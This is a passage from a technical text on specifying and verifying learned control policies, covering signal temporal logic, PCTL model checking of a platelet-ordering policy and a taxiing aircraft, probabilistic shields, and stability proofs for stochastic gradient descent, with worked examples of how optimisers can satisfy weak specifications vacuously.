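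| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common, no pedestrian | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrian | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrian or cyclist | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The high percentages aren't accident rates, because the search was designed to find violations and one broken rule of any rank was enough to count. The error values are a better indication of severity. The trained policy did slightly worse than the planner in common scenarios but much better in near-accidents.

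The same scenario can also produce opposite failures, depending on its parameters. In one scenario, the self-driving car goes straight through a junction while an oncoming car turns left across its path. With some parameters the self-driving car fails to yield and collides, while with others it swerves clear but leaves the drivable area and crosses to the wrong side of the road.

### Lexicographic planning

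A planner can also use the ranking directly to choose a manoeuvre by lexicographic comparison. The manoeuvre with the lower penalty on the top rule wins, and lower-ranked rules only break ties. Halder and colleagues use this for a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third. The penalty for each rule is zero if the car satisfies it and otherwise depends on how far the robustness is below zero.

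| Manoeuvre | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overtakes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtakes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Stays in lane and collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined cost is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane. The lane cost is at most 3 and the progress cost at most 6, so the two lower rules contribute at most 27, less than 32. The combined cost therefore gives the same order as the lexicographic comparison, and an ordinary optimiser can minimise it. Unlike the error value, it also reflects how severe each violation is.

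The costs in the table are whole numbers because Halder and colleagues group the exact costs into intervals. Without grouping, a trivial difference on a high-ranked rule would outweigh a large difference on a lower-ranked one, so costs of 3.005 and 100 would beat costs of 3.006 and 2. Grouping can also reverse a choice. Of the two manoeuvres that don't return to the lane, the one that gets furthest has a slightly lower exact progress cost, but both costs fall into the same interval, so the lane rule decides between them. An optimiser can also exploit the intervals. If speeding by 1 and by 9 kilometres per hour falls into the same interval, a car that has to speed by 1 can speed by 9 without increasing its cost on that rule.

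Standard robustness would also give the first two overtaking manoeuvres the same lane score, since both leave the lane by the same maximum distance. Halder and colleagues therefore add a penalty for how long a violation lasts. With a weight of 1 for time, being 1 metre outside the lane for a fifth of the planning period gives a total penalty of about 1.2, and for four fifths about 1.8. Because the planner breaks rules on purpose, they recommend that a safety operator or an automated check approve each manoeuvre, with a fail-safe manoeuvre ready if approval is refused.

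### A regulator who sees only the behaviour

Checking a policy against an STL rule requires only a recording of a run, so someone without access to the policy's code or weights can do it. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure in which a regulator writes STL rules, records runs of the policy and reports the results to its designer, who changes the reward and retrains.

The report gives three robustness figures for each rule: the average over all runs, the lowest value, and the average over the runs that broke the rule. Regulators can also weight the rules by importance. If the lowest value is far below the average for runs that broke the rule, they recommend studying rare cases. If all three figures are strongly negative, they ask for a better policy.

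Sakano and colleagues tried one round of this on a driver for the video game Mario Kart and on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

| Rule | Runs satisfying it, before | After | Lowest robustness, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kart: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% | −12 | −10 |
| Kart: if off the track, return within 60 steps | 8% | 99% | −19 | −19 |
| Kart: don't accelerate until a sharp turn levels out | 87% | 95% | −2.14 | −2.14 |
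| Robot: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% | −1.66 | −0.88 |
| Robot: move away from obstacles within 50 steps | 45% | 67% | −0.23 | −0.22 |

Compliance improved on every rule, but the worst violation became less severe on only three. The compliance gains average 39.5 percentage points. The published average of 43.8 per cent seems to come from a caption that lists the gain for sharp turns as 53 instead of 27.

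The speed limit shows why regulators need more than one figure. Before retraining, 70 per cent of runs broke the limit, by 11.45 km/h on average, but the average robustness over all runs was only −0.13 because the slow runs cancelled out the fast ones. The average violation can also mislead. For the rule on accelerating, the average violation worsened from −1.56 to −2.13 even though fewer runs broke the rule, probably because the mild violations had disappeared.

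It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the regulator's feedback, because the new robot policy also had a few hundred extra training episodes. Sakano and colleagues describe the original policy as under-trained, and they didn't train a comparison policy for the same time without the feedback. They also report a 27 per cent improvement in smooth navigation on the real robot, but they describe those trials only by comparing paths, and the figure matches the gain for sharp turns in simulation.

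Some of the rules would also be easy to exploit. For example, a kart could keep satisfying the track rule by repeatedly cutting across the grass for 60 steps and then touching the track for one.

Once someone notices a shortcut like this, an STL formula can describe it. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) trained a cart to balance a pole while moving to region A on the left and then region B on the right. The cart earned 2 points per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B. Some policies stayed on the left and collected about 800 points per run. The researchers then ended any run in which the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. After this change, all ten training attempts reached about 3,000 points.

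### Uncertain positions and random behaviour

Like LTL, STL judges one run at a time, so requirements that compare runs need an extension, HyperSTL.

STL also takes the signal as given. In *ScenicRules*, the simulator supplies the exact positions of every car and pedestrian, but a real car has to estimate them. A robustness of 0.5 metres protects against measurement errors of up to 0.5 metres, but not against a pedestrian whom the detector misses. The signal contains no distance to that pedestrian, so the computed robustness can be high even when the car is about to hit them.

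Plain STL has no probabilities, so it can't express how often a random policy may break a rule. Chance-constrained versions of STL add probabilities to the predicates. In 2018, Jha, Raman, Sadigh and Seshia proposed one for vehicles with uncertain perception. A rule can then require that d > 5 with probability at least 0.99, given the sensor data.

If the error in the measured distance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the planner has to keep a measured distance of at least 5 + 2.33 × 0.5 = 6.16 metres. For common error distributions like this one, the rule becomes an ordinary inequality with a larger margin, which a planner can handle.

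This approach assumes that the error distribution is known. If the standard deviation is really 1 metre, a measured distance of 6.16 metres leaves a 12 per cent chance of being too close, not 1 per cent. An optimiser makes this worse because it will often keep only the minimum permitted distance.

The limit in this example also applies to each moment separately. Over 100 moments with independent errors, the chance of at least one violation is about 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent for the whole drive without assuming independence, the planner can allow a 0.01 per cent chance of violation at each moment, which requires a measured distance of about 6.86 metres.

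Bozkurt and colleagues use a similar idea for training. They treat each predicate as if its value had random noise, so a car exactly on a boundary satisfies it with probability 0.5, and they reward the learner according to these probabilities. They also give the learner a memory of which time limits are running, since robustness depends on the whole history of a run. They tested the method on five simulated control tasks, with requirements such as returning to a central region within 30 steps of visiting a target. Their policies satisfied the full specification on all or nearly all runs, while learners rewarded with robustness did much worse. The noise is meant to encourage larger margins and does not measure any sensor's errors.

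Conformal prediction avoids assuming a particular error distribution. It uses past errors to put a bound on the next one. To apply it to STL, an engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Record 99 drives that had no part in training the predictor.
2. For each drive, subtract the actual robustness from the predicted robustness.
3. Sort these 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, say 0.8 metres.
4. For a new drive, subtract 0.8 from the predicted robustness. The actual robustness will be at least this high with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

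If the predicted robustness is 1.0, the lower bound on the actual robustness is 0.2. Because this bound is positive, the drive will satisfy the rule with at least the probability chosen for the bound. The bound holds even if the predictor is poor, though it will then be too loose to be useful. Yu, Zhao, Yin and Lindemann (2026) apply conformal prediction to planning among other moving agents. They draw regions around the agents' predicted paths and plan for the worst case inside those regions.

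The main assumption is that the new drive is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Drives sampled independently under the same conditions satisfy this. The 95 per cent is an average over all conditions, so if one drive in ten takes place in rain and the bound holds for 99 per cent of dry drives, it could hold for only 59 per cent of wet ones. Rare failures also need a lot of data, since a bound that holds with 99.9 per cent probability requires at least 999 recorded drives.

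The 95 per cent figure assumes that new drives come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. This no longer holds if an engineer records drives with one planner and then trains a new planner to maximise the predicted robustness. The new planner may favour situations in which the predictor is too optimistic, and other drivers may react differently to it. The engineer then has to record drives with the new planner before the 95 per cent figure applies again.

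## Probabilistic temporal logic for a blood-platelet ordering policy

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994, limits how often a system may go wrong. It attaches a probability bound to each of LTL's temporal operators. For the hospital delivery robot, P≤0.01(F contact) means that the probability of ever touching a person is at most 1 per cent. The cautious policy satisfies this formula, but the hasty one violates it because it collides on 2 per cent of trips.

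### Bounds and queries

The formula P≤p(ψ) is true in a state if a run starting there satisfies ψ with probability at most p. The bound can also use <, ≥ or >. The condition ψ can be X φ or φ₁ U φ₂, with the same meanings as in LTL, or φ₁ U≤n φ₂, which also requires φ₂ to become true within n steps. "Eventually" and "always" can be defined from these.

Because P≤p(ψ) is itself true or false in each state, one bound can go inside another. PCTL can therefore express what LTL couldn't for the robot in the locked cupboard, that a request must always remain possible:

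P≥1(G P>0(F request))

The robot must, with probability 1, stay in states from which a request still has some chance of arriving. Changing the inner bound to P≥0.9(F≤1000 request) also rules out a robot that parks where a nurse passes once a year.

A model checker is a program that takes a model and a formula and works out whether the formula holds. Probabilistic model checkers can also return the probability itself, in answer to a query written P=?(ψ). Suppose a machine keeps running at each step with probability 0.9, finishes with probability 0.09 and fails with probability 0.01. Let x be the probability that it ever fails. It either fails now or keeps running and faces the same odds again, so

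x = 0.01 + 0.9x, which gives x = 0.1.

For a deadline of n steps, the equation becomes xₙ = 0.01 + 0.9xₙ₋₁ with x₀ = 0. The solution is xₙ = 0.1(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is about 0.065 for ten steps. The machine therefore satisfies P≤0.07(F≤10 fail) but violates P≤0.07(F fail).

For a larger chain, the model checker solves one such equation per state. It first finds the states that can't reach the target and sets their probability to zero. Otherwise a state that only loops back to itself would give the equation x = x, which any number solves.

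PRISM and Storm are two widely used probabilistic model checkers. PRISM is also the name of the language in which people usually write the models. The machine takes one line, where state 0 is running, 1 is finished and 2 is failed:

`[] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=0) + 0.09:(s'=1) + 0.01:(s'=2);`

### The blood bank

A shortage of platelets endangers patients with cancer or serious bleeding. But platelets keep for only about five days, so a blood bank that orders too many wastes some. Gross trained a neural network to place the orders and checked the network with COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies to the probabilistic model checker Storm.

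The model is based on a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. It counts stock in units of four platelet pools and records the weekday, any pending order and how many units have one, two, three, four or five days left. Each day goes as follows:

1. On a weekday, the policy orders between 0 and 30 units, provided that stock and order together don't exceed 30. It can't order at weekends.
2. Random demand arrives, averaging from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays, and the bank issues the oldest units first.
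3. The bank discards any units that have reached their last day, and the order arrives for the next morning.

If three units are on their last day and demand is one, the bank issues one and discards two. The training penalty was 5 for each unit of unmet demand and 1 for each expired unit.

The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, because it includes every order the policy could place. COOL-MC builds only the part the trained policy can reach. It starts in the initial state, runs the network to get an order, adds every state that could follow from that order, and repeats this for each new state. For the first query below, the resulting Markov chain has 5,209 states.

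| Query | Meaning | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P=?(F≤200 empty) | the shelf is empty at some point within 200 steps | 0.029 |
| P=?(F≤200 full) | the shelf reaches 30 units within 200 steps | 0.0105 |
| P=?(stock ≥ 5 U≤200 empty) | the shelf becomes empty without first holding between 1 and 4 units | 0.015 |

The model takes two steps per day, one for the order and one for the demand, so 200 steps cover 100 days. If the risk stayed constant, 2.9 per cent over 100 days would be about 10 per cent over a year.

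The policy easily meets the 5 per cent limit, but its probability is far above the lowest achievable, which is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ according to Storm's analysis of the full MDP. A simulation would need around three billion runs to see one such event, which is a good reason to compute the probability instead.

From the third query, Gross concludes that about half of all stockouts come without warning, while the other half follow a gradual decline that gives staff time to react. This overstates the share of gradual declines, because the formula excludes any run in which stock was ever below five units, even if stock recovered and then ran out suddenly weeks later. The share of sudden stockouts could therefore be well above half.

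### What "empty" leaves out

The label "empty" describes the shelf after the day's demand and the next morning's delivery. Suppose the bank has 6 units on a Wednesday, has ordered 8, and faces demand for 9. Three units go unmet, but the next state has 8 units in stock, so it isn't labelled "empty". The 2.9 per cent is therefore not the probability that a patient goes without platelets.

An optimiser could exploit this with a policy that orders 20 units every Friday and one unit on every other weekday. A delivery every morning from Tuesday to Saturday keeps the shelf from being empty, and Friday's order almost always lasts the weekend. Over 100 days, the probability of an empty shelf is less than one in 100,000, which is well within the 5 per cent limit. But the policy orders only 24 units a week, while demand averages 36. The trained policy had no incentive to do this, because training penalised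 unmet demand directly.

"Full" is a similarly weak stand-in for waste, since units can expire on a half-empty shelf.

### What the checks revealed about the policy

Gross also used the queries to study how the policy makes its decisions. One method removes an input from the network, rebuilds the chain and repeats the query. Without the count of the freshest units, the probability of an empty shelf rises from 2.9 to about 33 per cent. Removing the weekday slightly lowers this probability, which is surprising for a bank that can't order at weekends. Removing the pending order changes nothing. Gross suggests that the policy has learned to manage without this input, but an order always arrives before the next decision, so the input gives the policy no information.

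Another method replaces one action with another. The policy orders 14 units in 11.8 per cent of the reachable states. Cutting all these orders to 6 units changes the result only from 0.029 to 0.0287. Gross infers that the policy places the 14-unit orders when stock is ample. The change might also be small because the policy rarely visits those states, which could account for much less than 11.8 per cent of days.

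### Larger models and networks

One more day of shelf life would multiply the number of ways to fill the shelf by six, from about 325,000 to 1.95 million. Building only the reachable states delays this problem but does not solve it.

Recent experiments are still small. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had large language models write the weights of policy networks as numbers, without training, and checked each network with COOL-MC and Storm. The largest environment had 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Even at this size, the language models often wrote a matrix with 31 or 33 rows instead of 32.

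An exact check is useful because a policy can choose optimal actions in almost every state and still fail its requirement. In one task, a language model had to program a taxi to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. In one trial, the language model's first network satisfied this with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of states. After the language model corrected the network using a list of its mistakes, the share of optimal actions rose to 98.4 per cent, but the probability of satisfying the requirement fell to 0. A single bad action can cause this if every run passes through the state where the policy takes it. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the probability was 1 again.

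A formula also does not cover what happens after its goal is reached. Six networks built for two taxi jobs each completed both jobs with probability 1. When Gross checked them on three jobs, two of the networks completed the third job with probability 0.

### A camera replaced by a table

A policy that takes camera images as input is harder to check than the platelet policy, which takes eight whole numbers, because nobody can list the possible images or their probabilities. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoided modelling the images. They studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, takes a colour photograph of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the line.

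The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 test images for which they knew the right answers, and counted its errors. For the heading, this gave the following probabilities:

| True heading | TaxiNet reports straight | TaxiNet reports left | TaxiNet reports right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

In the model, this table and a similar one for distance replace the camera and the network. The tables' size depends on the number of possible answers, not on the number of pixels or weights. The tables, a simple controller and simple rules for the aircraft's movement together form a Markov chain. PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the line.

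An aircraft on the line and heading straight should keep going straight. At the first decision, however, the controller turns it right with probability 0.27, mostly because TaxiNet wrongly reports that it is heading left. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and heading right. At the second decision, the controller turns it right again with probability 0.037, which takes it past the 35-degree limit. The probability of this failure within two decisions is therefore about 1 per cent.

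This figure holds only if the error rates are the same in use as in the test images, and if each error is independent of the last. Păsăreanu and colleagues state the first assumption. The second is doubtful for a camera, because consecutive images of the same taxiway look alike. In the model, TaxiNet mistakes a right heading for a left one three times in a row with probability 0.107³, or about 0.1 per cent. If a shadow on the tarmac causes the mistake, the same shadow will probably be in the next image, and the probability of three mistakes in a row could be closer to 10 per cent.

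The same assumption affects an added safeguard, which checks the network's internal values and rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. After each rejection, the system takes another picture. About 82 per cent of images pass, and heading accuracy rises from 70 to 76 per cent. The system gives up after ten rejections in a row. If the images are independent, this happens about once in 30 million attempts, but a dirty lens could cause all ten rejections.

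The table also contains sampling error. TaxiNet never reported "right" for any of the 2,101 images with a left heading, so the model gives this error a probability of zero, but the true rate could be as high as 0.14 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but left out errors they hadn't observed. The computation couldn't get beyond a horizon of four steps in two hours, whereas PRISM handled 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

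### Changing conditions and hidden groups

TaxiNet's error rates depend strongly on the light. A later paper, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), reports results separately for bright and dark images. For an aircraft on the line and heading straight, TaxiNet was right on 964 bright images and gave one particular wrong heading on 44. On dark images, it was right on 499 and gave the same wrong heading on 621.

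The paper's method looks for a limit ε on the probability of failure at the next step. If the limit holds now and nothing fails, it must hold again one step later. If the chosen ε doesn't meet this condition, the method tries a higher value. With ε = 0.001, the probability of failure over 100 steps is at most about 9.5 per cent.

A single table for all conditions can hide one condition that accounts for nearly all the risk. Suppose 10 per cent of taxiing takes place in the dark and the overall probability of leaving the taxiway is 1 per cent. The probability could then be 0.1 per cent in daylight and 9.1 per cent in the dark. A constraint that only keeps the overall probability below 1 per cent does not require an optimiser to even out the two.

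PCTL can set a limit for each group if the model records the groups. The formula dark → P≤0.01(F off_taxiway), checked in every starting state, would reject this system. But the platelet model has no information about patients, so no formula over it can show whether shortages fall mainly on patients with one blood type.

If the transition probabilities are uncertain, an interval model gives each one a range instead of a single number. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses such a model, an interval MDP, for systems whose cameras make errors at unknown rates. The model checker computes the best and worst results over all values in these ranges.

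For the machine above, suppose the probability of continuing is still 0.9 but the probability of failing at each step is between 0.005 and 0.02. The probability of ever failing is then between 0.05 and 0.2. This proves that the machine meets a limit of 0.2, but deciding whether it meets a limit of 0.1 requires more data. These results hold only if the intervals contain the true rates, so intervals measured only in daylight don't establish a limit for operation at night.

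### Shields with a threshold

Whereas a classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, a probabilistic shield blocks only those whose risk is above a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a Python library that builds such shields from a PRISM model. For each state s and action a, it computes

risk(s, a) = the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · Pmin(s′),

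where Pmin(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′. The learner may take an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

For the delivery robot, going forward from an occupied corridor has a risk of 0.1 and waiting has a risk of 0. A shield with δ = 0.05 therefore makes the robot wait, and one with δ = 0.1 lets it go forward. Pranger and Könighofer tested two thresholds, 0.01 and 0.001, on a learner crossing slippery ground beside lava. With either threshold, the shielded learner rarely fell in, while a learner without a shield kept falling in throughout training. TempestPy lists every state individually, so for now it works only for small models.

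Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the threshold. This is true for the risk of each action, but not for the whole run, because the calculation assumes that the learner will take the safest available actions afterwards. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three stages. The first two each offer a safe action and one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and the last has an unavoidable 10 per cent chance of disaster.

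With a threshold of 0.2, the risky action at the first stage has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the shield allows it. The calculation is the same at the second stage, so the shield allows the risky action again. A learner that takes both has a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271. If the risky actions earn more reward, training will favour this policy.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always keep the probability of an accident within a limit without interfering with policies that already meet it. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to room A or room B, each room has one harmless action and one dangerous action that always causes an accident, and the limit is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one room is within the limit. When the robot is in room A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in room B. If the shield allows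 the dangerous action in both rooms, a policy that takes it in both will always cause an accident. If the shield blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. The same conflict exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

Heck and colleagues therefore offer several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the learner behaves as safely as possible on the paths it didn't take. It never blocks a policy that meets the limit, but may let through one that doesn't. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths. This guarantees that the policy meets the limit, but in their experiments it permitted only the same actions as a classical shield.

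They also build shields step by step from records of what the learner tried to do. Each step allows one more choice, provided that the worst policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. In the example, a shield that allows the dangerous action in room A has to refuse it in room B. The shield can change only between runs, because updating it during a run can let unsafe policies through.

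### Choosing between policies that pass

A PCTL bound does not distinguish between policies that meet it. With a limit of 5 per cent, the trained platelet policy, at 2.9 per cent, and the best possible policy, at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, both pass. The query P=? separates them by risk but does not measure cost.

PRISM and Storm extend PCTL with reward operators, which compute expected totals. The modeller assigns a number to each state or action, and the model checker adds these up along each run and averages over all runs. For the machine above, counting 1 per step gives the equation e = 1 + 0.9e, so it runs for 10 steps on average. For the blood bank, computing the expected unmet demand would show that the policy of ordering 24 units a week falls short by at least 12 units a week on average. A manager could then limit the expected shortage and, among the policies that meet the limit, choose the one with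 the least waste.

Gross used a related query for expected time to find out how soon the policy first places an order of each size. The policy never orders six or seven of the 31 sizes (the paper gives both numbers). It first orders 19 units after about 400 million steps on average, or more than half a million years.

Constrained policy improvement searches for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy a PCTL formula. The algorithm in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* starts with a policy that satisfies P≥λ(ψ). For each state in turn, it computes the probability of satisfying ψ if the agent takes a different action there and follows the current policy afterwards. It discards actions for which this probability is below λ and switches to the best of the rest if that raises the reward.

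The paper claims that the resulting policy always satisfies the formula and that no change in a single state can improve it, though a better policy may exist. The algorithm can also make random changes to escape these local optima. On a six-state grid with a formula that required avoiding a hazard, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 attempts.

The claim that the formula always stays satisfied has the same flaw as the shield's threshold, because the algorithm tests each state separately. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a robot has an even chance of failing at once or reaching a second state, where its current action always succeeds. Its total probability of success is 0.5, which just meets the requirement. Another action in the second state earns more but succeeds only half the time. That action passes the test for that state, so the algorithm switches to it, and the total probability falls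 to 0.25. Running a model checker on the finished policy would detect the violation.

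## Hoare logic with expected values for stochastic gradient descent

A specification can also apply to the algorithm that trains a policy. In *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs*, Barthe, Espitau and colleagues (2018) extended Hoare logic to compare two runs of a randomised program. They used it to prove that the result of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, doesn't depend much on any single training example.

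Training adjusts a model's parameters w to reduce a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the model does on an example. With n examples and T steps, the algorithm is:

```
w := w₀
for t = 0, 1, ..., T − 1:
    draw i at random from 1, ..., n
    w := w − αₜ · (gradient of the loss on example i at w)
```

The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the parameters the opposite way. The step size αₜ controls how far they move.

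Suppose a hospital wants to predict how long a delivery trip takes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model is a single number w, used as the prediction for every trip. For a trip that took z, the loss is half the squared error, (w − z)²/2, and its gradient is w − z. With w = 0.5, z = 1 and a step size of 0.01, one gradient step moves w to 0.505.

### Uniform stability

Take two training sets, S and S′, that differ in one example. A training algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for every such pair and every example z,

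(average loss on z after training on S) − (average loss on z after training on S′) ≤ ε

The averages are over the algorithm's random draws. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff studied this property in 2002 as a protection against overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. If an algorithm is ε-uniformly stable, its average loss on new examples from the same source exceeds its average training loss by at most ε.

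Uniform stability is weaker than differential privacy, though both compare two databases that differ in one record. An algorithm that outputs the exact mean of 10,000 delivery times is very stable, because one trip changes the mean by at most 0.0001. But anyone who knows the other 9,999 times can work out the last one from the mean.

### Pairing the random choices

Both training runs involve random choices, so the proof must pair outcomes of one run with outcomes of the other to compare them. It does this with a coupling, a joint distribution over pairs of outcomes whose marginals are the two runs' original distributions.

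Suppose a program rolls a fair die and adds x, where x is 0 in the first run and 0.1 in the second. If the two rolls are independent, the results differ by about 2 on average. If both runs use the same roll, the results differ by exactly 0.1. Both pairings are valid couplings because each run still rolls a fair die, so each gives an upper bound on the difference between the two average results. The second bound is more useful because it is smaller. The coupling is only used in the proof, so actual runs of the program don't need to share a roll.

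The logic of Barthe and colleagues, EpRHL, builds couplings one statement at a time. Its judgments have the form

{Φ; d} s₁ ∼f s₂ {Ψ; d′}

Here s₁ and s₂ are programs, often two copies of the same one. Φ and Ψ are true-or-false assertions about the pair of memories, d and d′ are distances between the memories, and f is a function of the form f(x) = ax + b, with a and b at least 0. The judgment means that if the two runs start in memories satisfying Φ, there is a coupling under which Ψ holds for every possible pair of final memories and the average of d′ is at most f(d).

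For the training algorithm, an assertion such as "both runs drew the same i" has to hold every time, while the distance between the parameters only has to be small on average. When one program follows another, the functions that bound this average distance combine. If the first program adds at most 0.1 to the average distance and the second at most doubles it, an initial average distance of x becomes at most 2(x + 0.1). Barthe and colleagues point out that earlier relational refinement types couldn't combine averages step by step.

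### The proof for convex losses

The proof makes three assumptions about the loss as a function of w:

- It is convex, or bowl-shaped.
- It is L-Lipschitz, so moving w by a distance x changes the loss by at most Lx.
- It is β-smooth, so moving w by a distance x changes the gradient by at most βx.

The delivery-time loss satisfies all three with L = 1 and β = 1, as long as w and z stay between 0 and 1. The step sizes must lie between 0 and 2/β. Both runs start from the same w₀, and their training sets differ only at position j. The proof then follows one pass through the loop:

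1. Couple the draws so that both runs pick the same position i. This leaves the parameters alone, so the distance x between them stays the same.
2. With probability 1/n, i = j and the runs use different examples. Each run moves by at most αₜL, possibly in opposite directions, so the distance grows to at most x + 2αₜL.
3. Otherwise the runs use the same example, and the distance doesn't grow. In the delivery model, a step multiplies it by |1 − αₜ|, which is at most 1 because αₜ is at most 2. A step size of 3 would double it.
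4. The average distance after the step is therefore at most (1/n)(x + 2αₜL) + (1 − 1/n)x = x + 2αₜL/n.
5. Over the whole loop, the average distance grows from 0 to at most 2L/n times the sum of the step sizes.
6. The loss changes by at most L times the distance, which gives the final bound:

ε = (2L²/n) · (α₀ + α₁ + … + α_(T−1))

For L = 1, a constant step size of 0.01, 1,000 steps and 10,000 examples, the step sizes add up to 10, so ε = 2 × 10/10,000 = 0.002.

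The bound grows with every step and reaches 1 after 500,000 steps, or 50 passes through the data. At that point it is uninformative, because the loss can't exceed 1. Hardt, Recht and Singer were the first to derive stability bounds for this algorithm, in *Train faster, generalize better* (2015), and they concluded that short training has benefits beyond saving time.

The true effect can be much smaller than the bound. In the delivery model, each step also shrinks any existing gap by 1 per cent, which the proof doesn't use. The average gap between the two predictions therefore never exceeds 1/n, or 0.0001, however long training lasts.

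Barthe and colleagues checked this proof by machine in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for probabilistic programs. The machine-checked proof takes about 400 lines, a third of them for mathematical facts. They stated the main properties of gradients and distances as axioms instead of proving them.

### What a small ε permits

An algorithm that ignores its data and returns w₀ is perfectly stable, with ε = 0. The formula also gives 0 if every step size is 0, so an optimiser that only had to lower the bound would set them all to 0 and not train, which is another case of vacuous satisfaction.

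A stable algorithm can also learn harmful behaviour. Suppose 10,000 recordings show a delivery robot that never stops for people, and a network learns to imitate it. Replacing one recording leaves 9,999 that show the same behaviour, so training on either set produces a dangerous robot, and the difference between the losses is tiny. The stability property compares losses, not behaviour, so a rule such as "never touches a person" needs a separate specification for the finished policy.

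The definition covers every example z, including the one that differs. If only one recording in 10,000 shows the robot stopping for a person, that recording can lower the average loss on the same situation by at most 0.002, compared with training on any other recording in its place. The bound therefore limits how much the network can learn from one example of a rare event, as well as the harm one bad example can do. The bounds add up when several examples differ, so someone who tampers with 100 of the 10,000 recordings could change the average loss by up to 0.2.

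The average over random draws also hides some variation. The 1,000 draws include position j in about 9.5 per cent of paired runs. In the rest, the final parameters are identical. The average of 0.002 therefore comes entirely from the 9.5 per cent, where each draw of the differing example can change the loss by 0.02. If an engineer trains with 50 random seeds and keeps the model that scores best on some test, the average over seeds no longer describes that model.

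### Neural networks and non-convex losses

Step 3 of the proof fails when the loss is not convex, as is usually the case for neural networks. Near a local maximum of the loss, the distance between two runs that use the same example can grow by a factor of up to 1 + αₜβ per step. With β = 1 and the same numbers as before, this growth compounds over 1,000 steps to give a bound of about 4.2, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

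Hardt and colleagues get a useful bound by making the steps shrink quickly, so that step t has size at most σ/t for some constant σ. Their argument divides training at a step t₀:

1. The chance that the runs draw the differing example before t₀ is at most t₀/n. If they do, the proof assumes the largest possible difference in loss, which is 1.
2. If they don't, their parameters are still equal at t₀. The later steps are short, so the average difference in loss is at most 2L²/(β(n − 1)) · (T/t₀)^(βσ).

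A later t₀ increases the first term and reduces the second. For L = β = σ = 1, with 1,000 steps and 10,000 examples, the two terms are about equal at t₀ = 45, and their sum is about 0.009. The convex bound for the same step sizes would be 0.0015. The non-convex bound depends heavily on smoothness and rises to about 0.18 when β = 100.

Many networks don't satisfy the smoothness assumption. In a ReLU network like those for ACAS Xu, the gradient can jump when a neuron switches between active and inactive.

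EpRHL can express the non-convex proof, but it needs an additional rule because the ordinary case rule splits on a condition about only one of the runs, and "the parameters are still equal" is a condition about both. Barthe and colleagues gave this proof only on paper because their EasyCrypt prototype couldn't yet split a loop in two. Research on stability continues with other variants of the algorithm, such as the one in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026), where each step carries over part of the previous one.

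### Working backwards with pre-expectations

Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity*, simplify the convex proof by starting at the end of the program. Given a distance between the final memories of two runs, their calculus computes an upper bound on its average from the initial memories. They call this bound a relational pre-expectation. The main rules are:

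- For an assignment, substitute the new value into the distance. If both runs perform w := w − 0.01(w − z) with the same z, the distance |w₁ − w₂| becomes 0.99|w₁ − w₂|.
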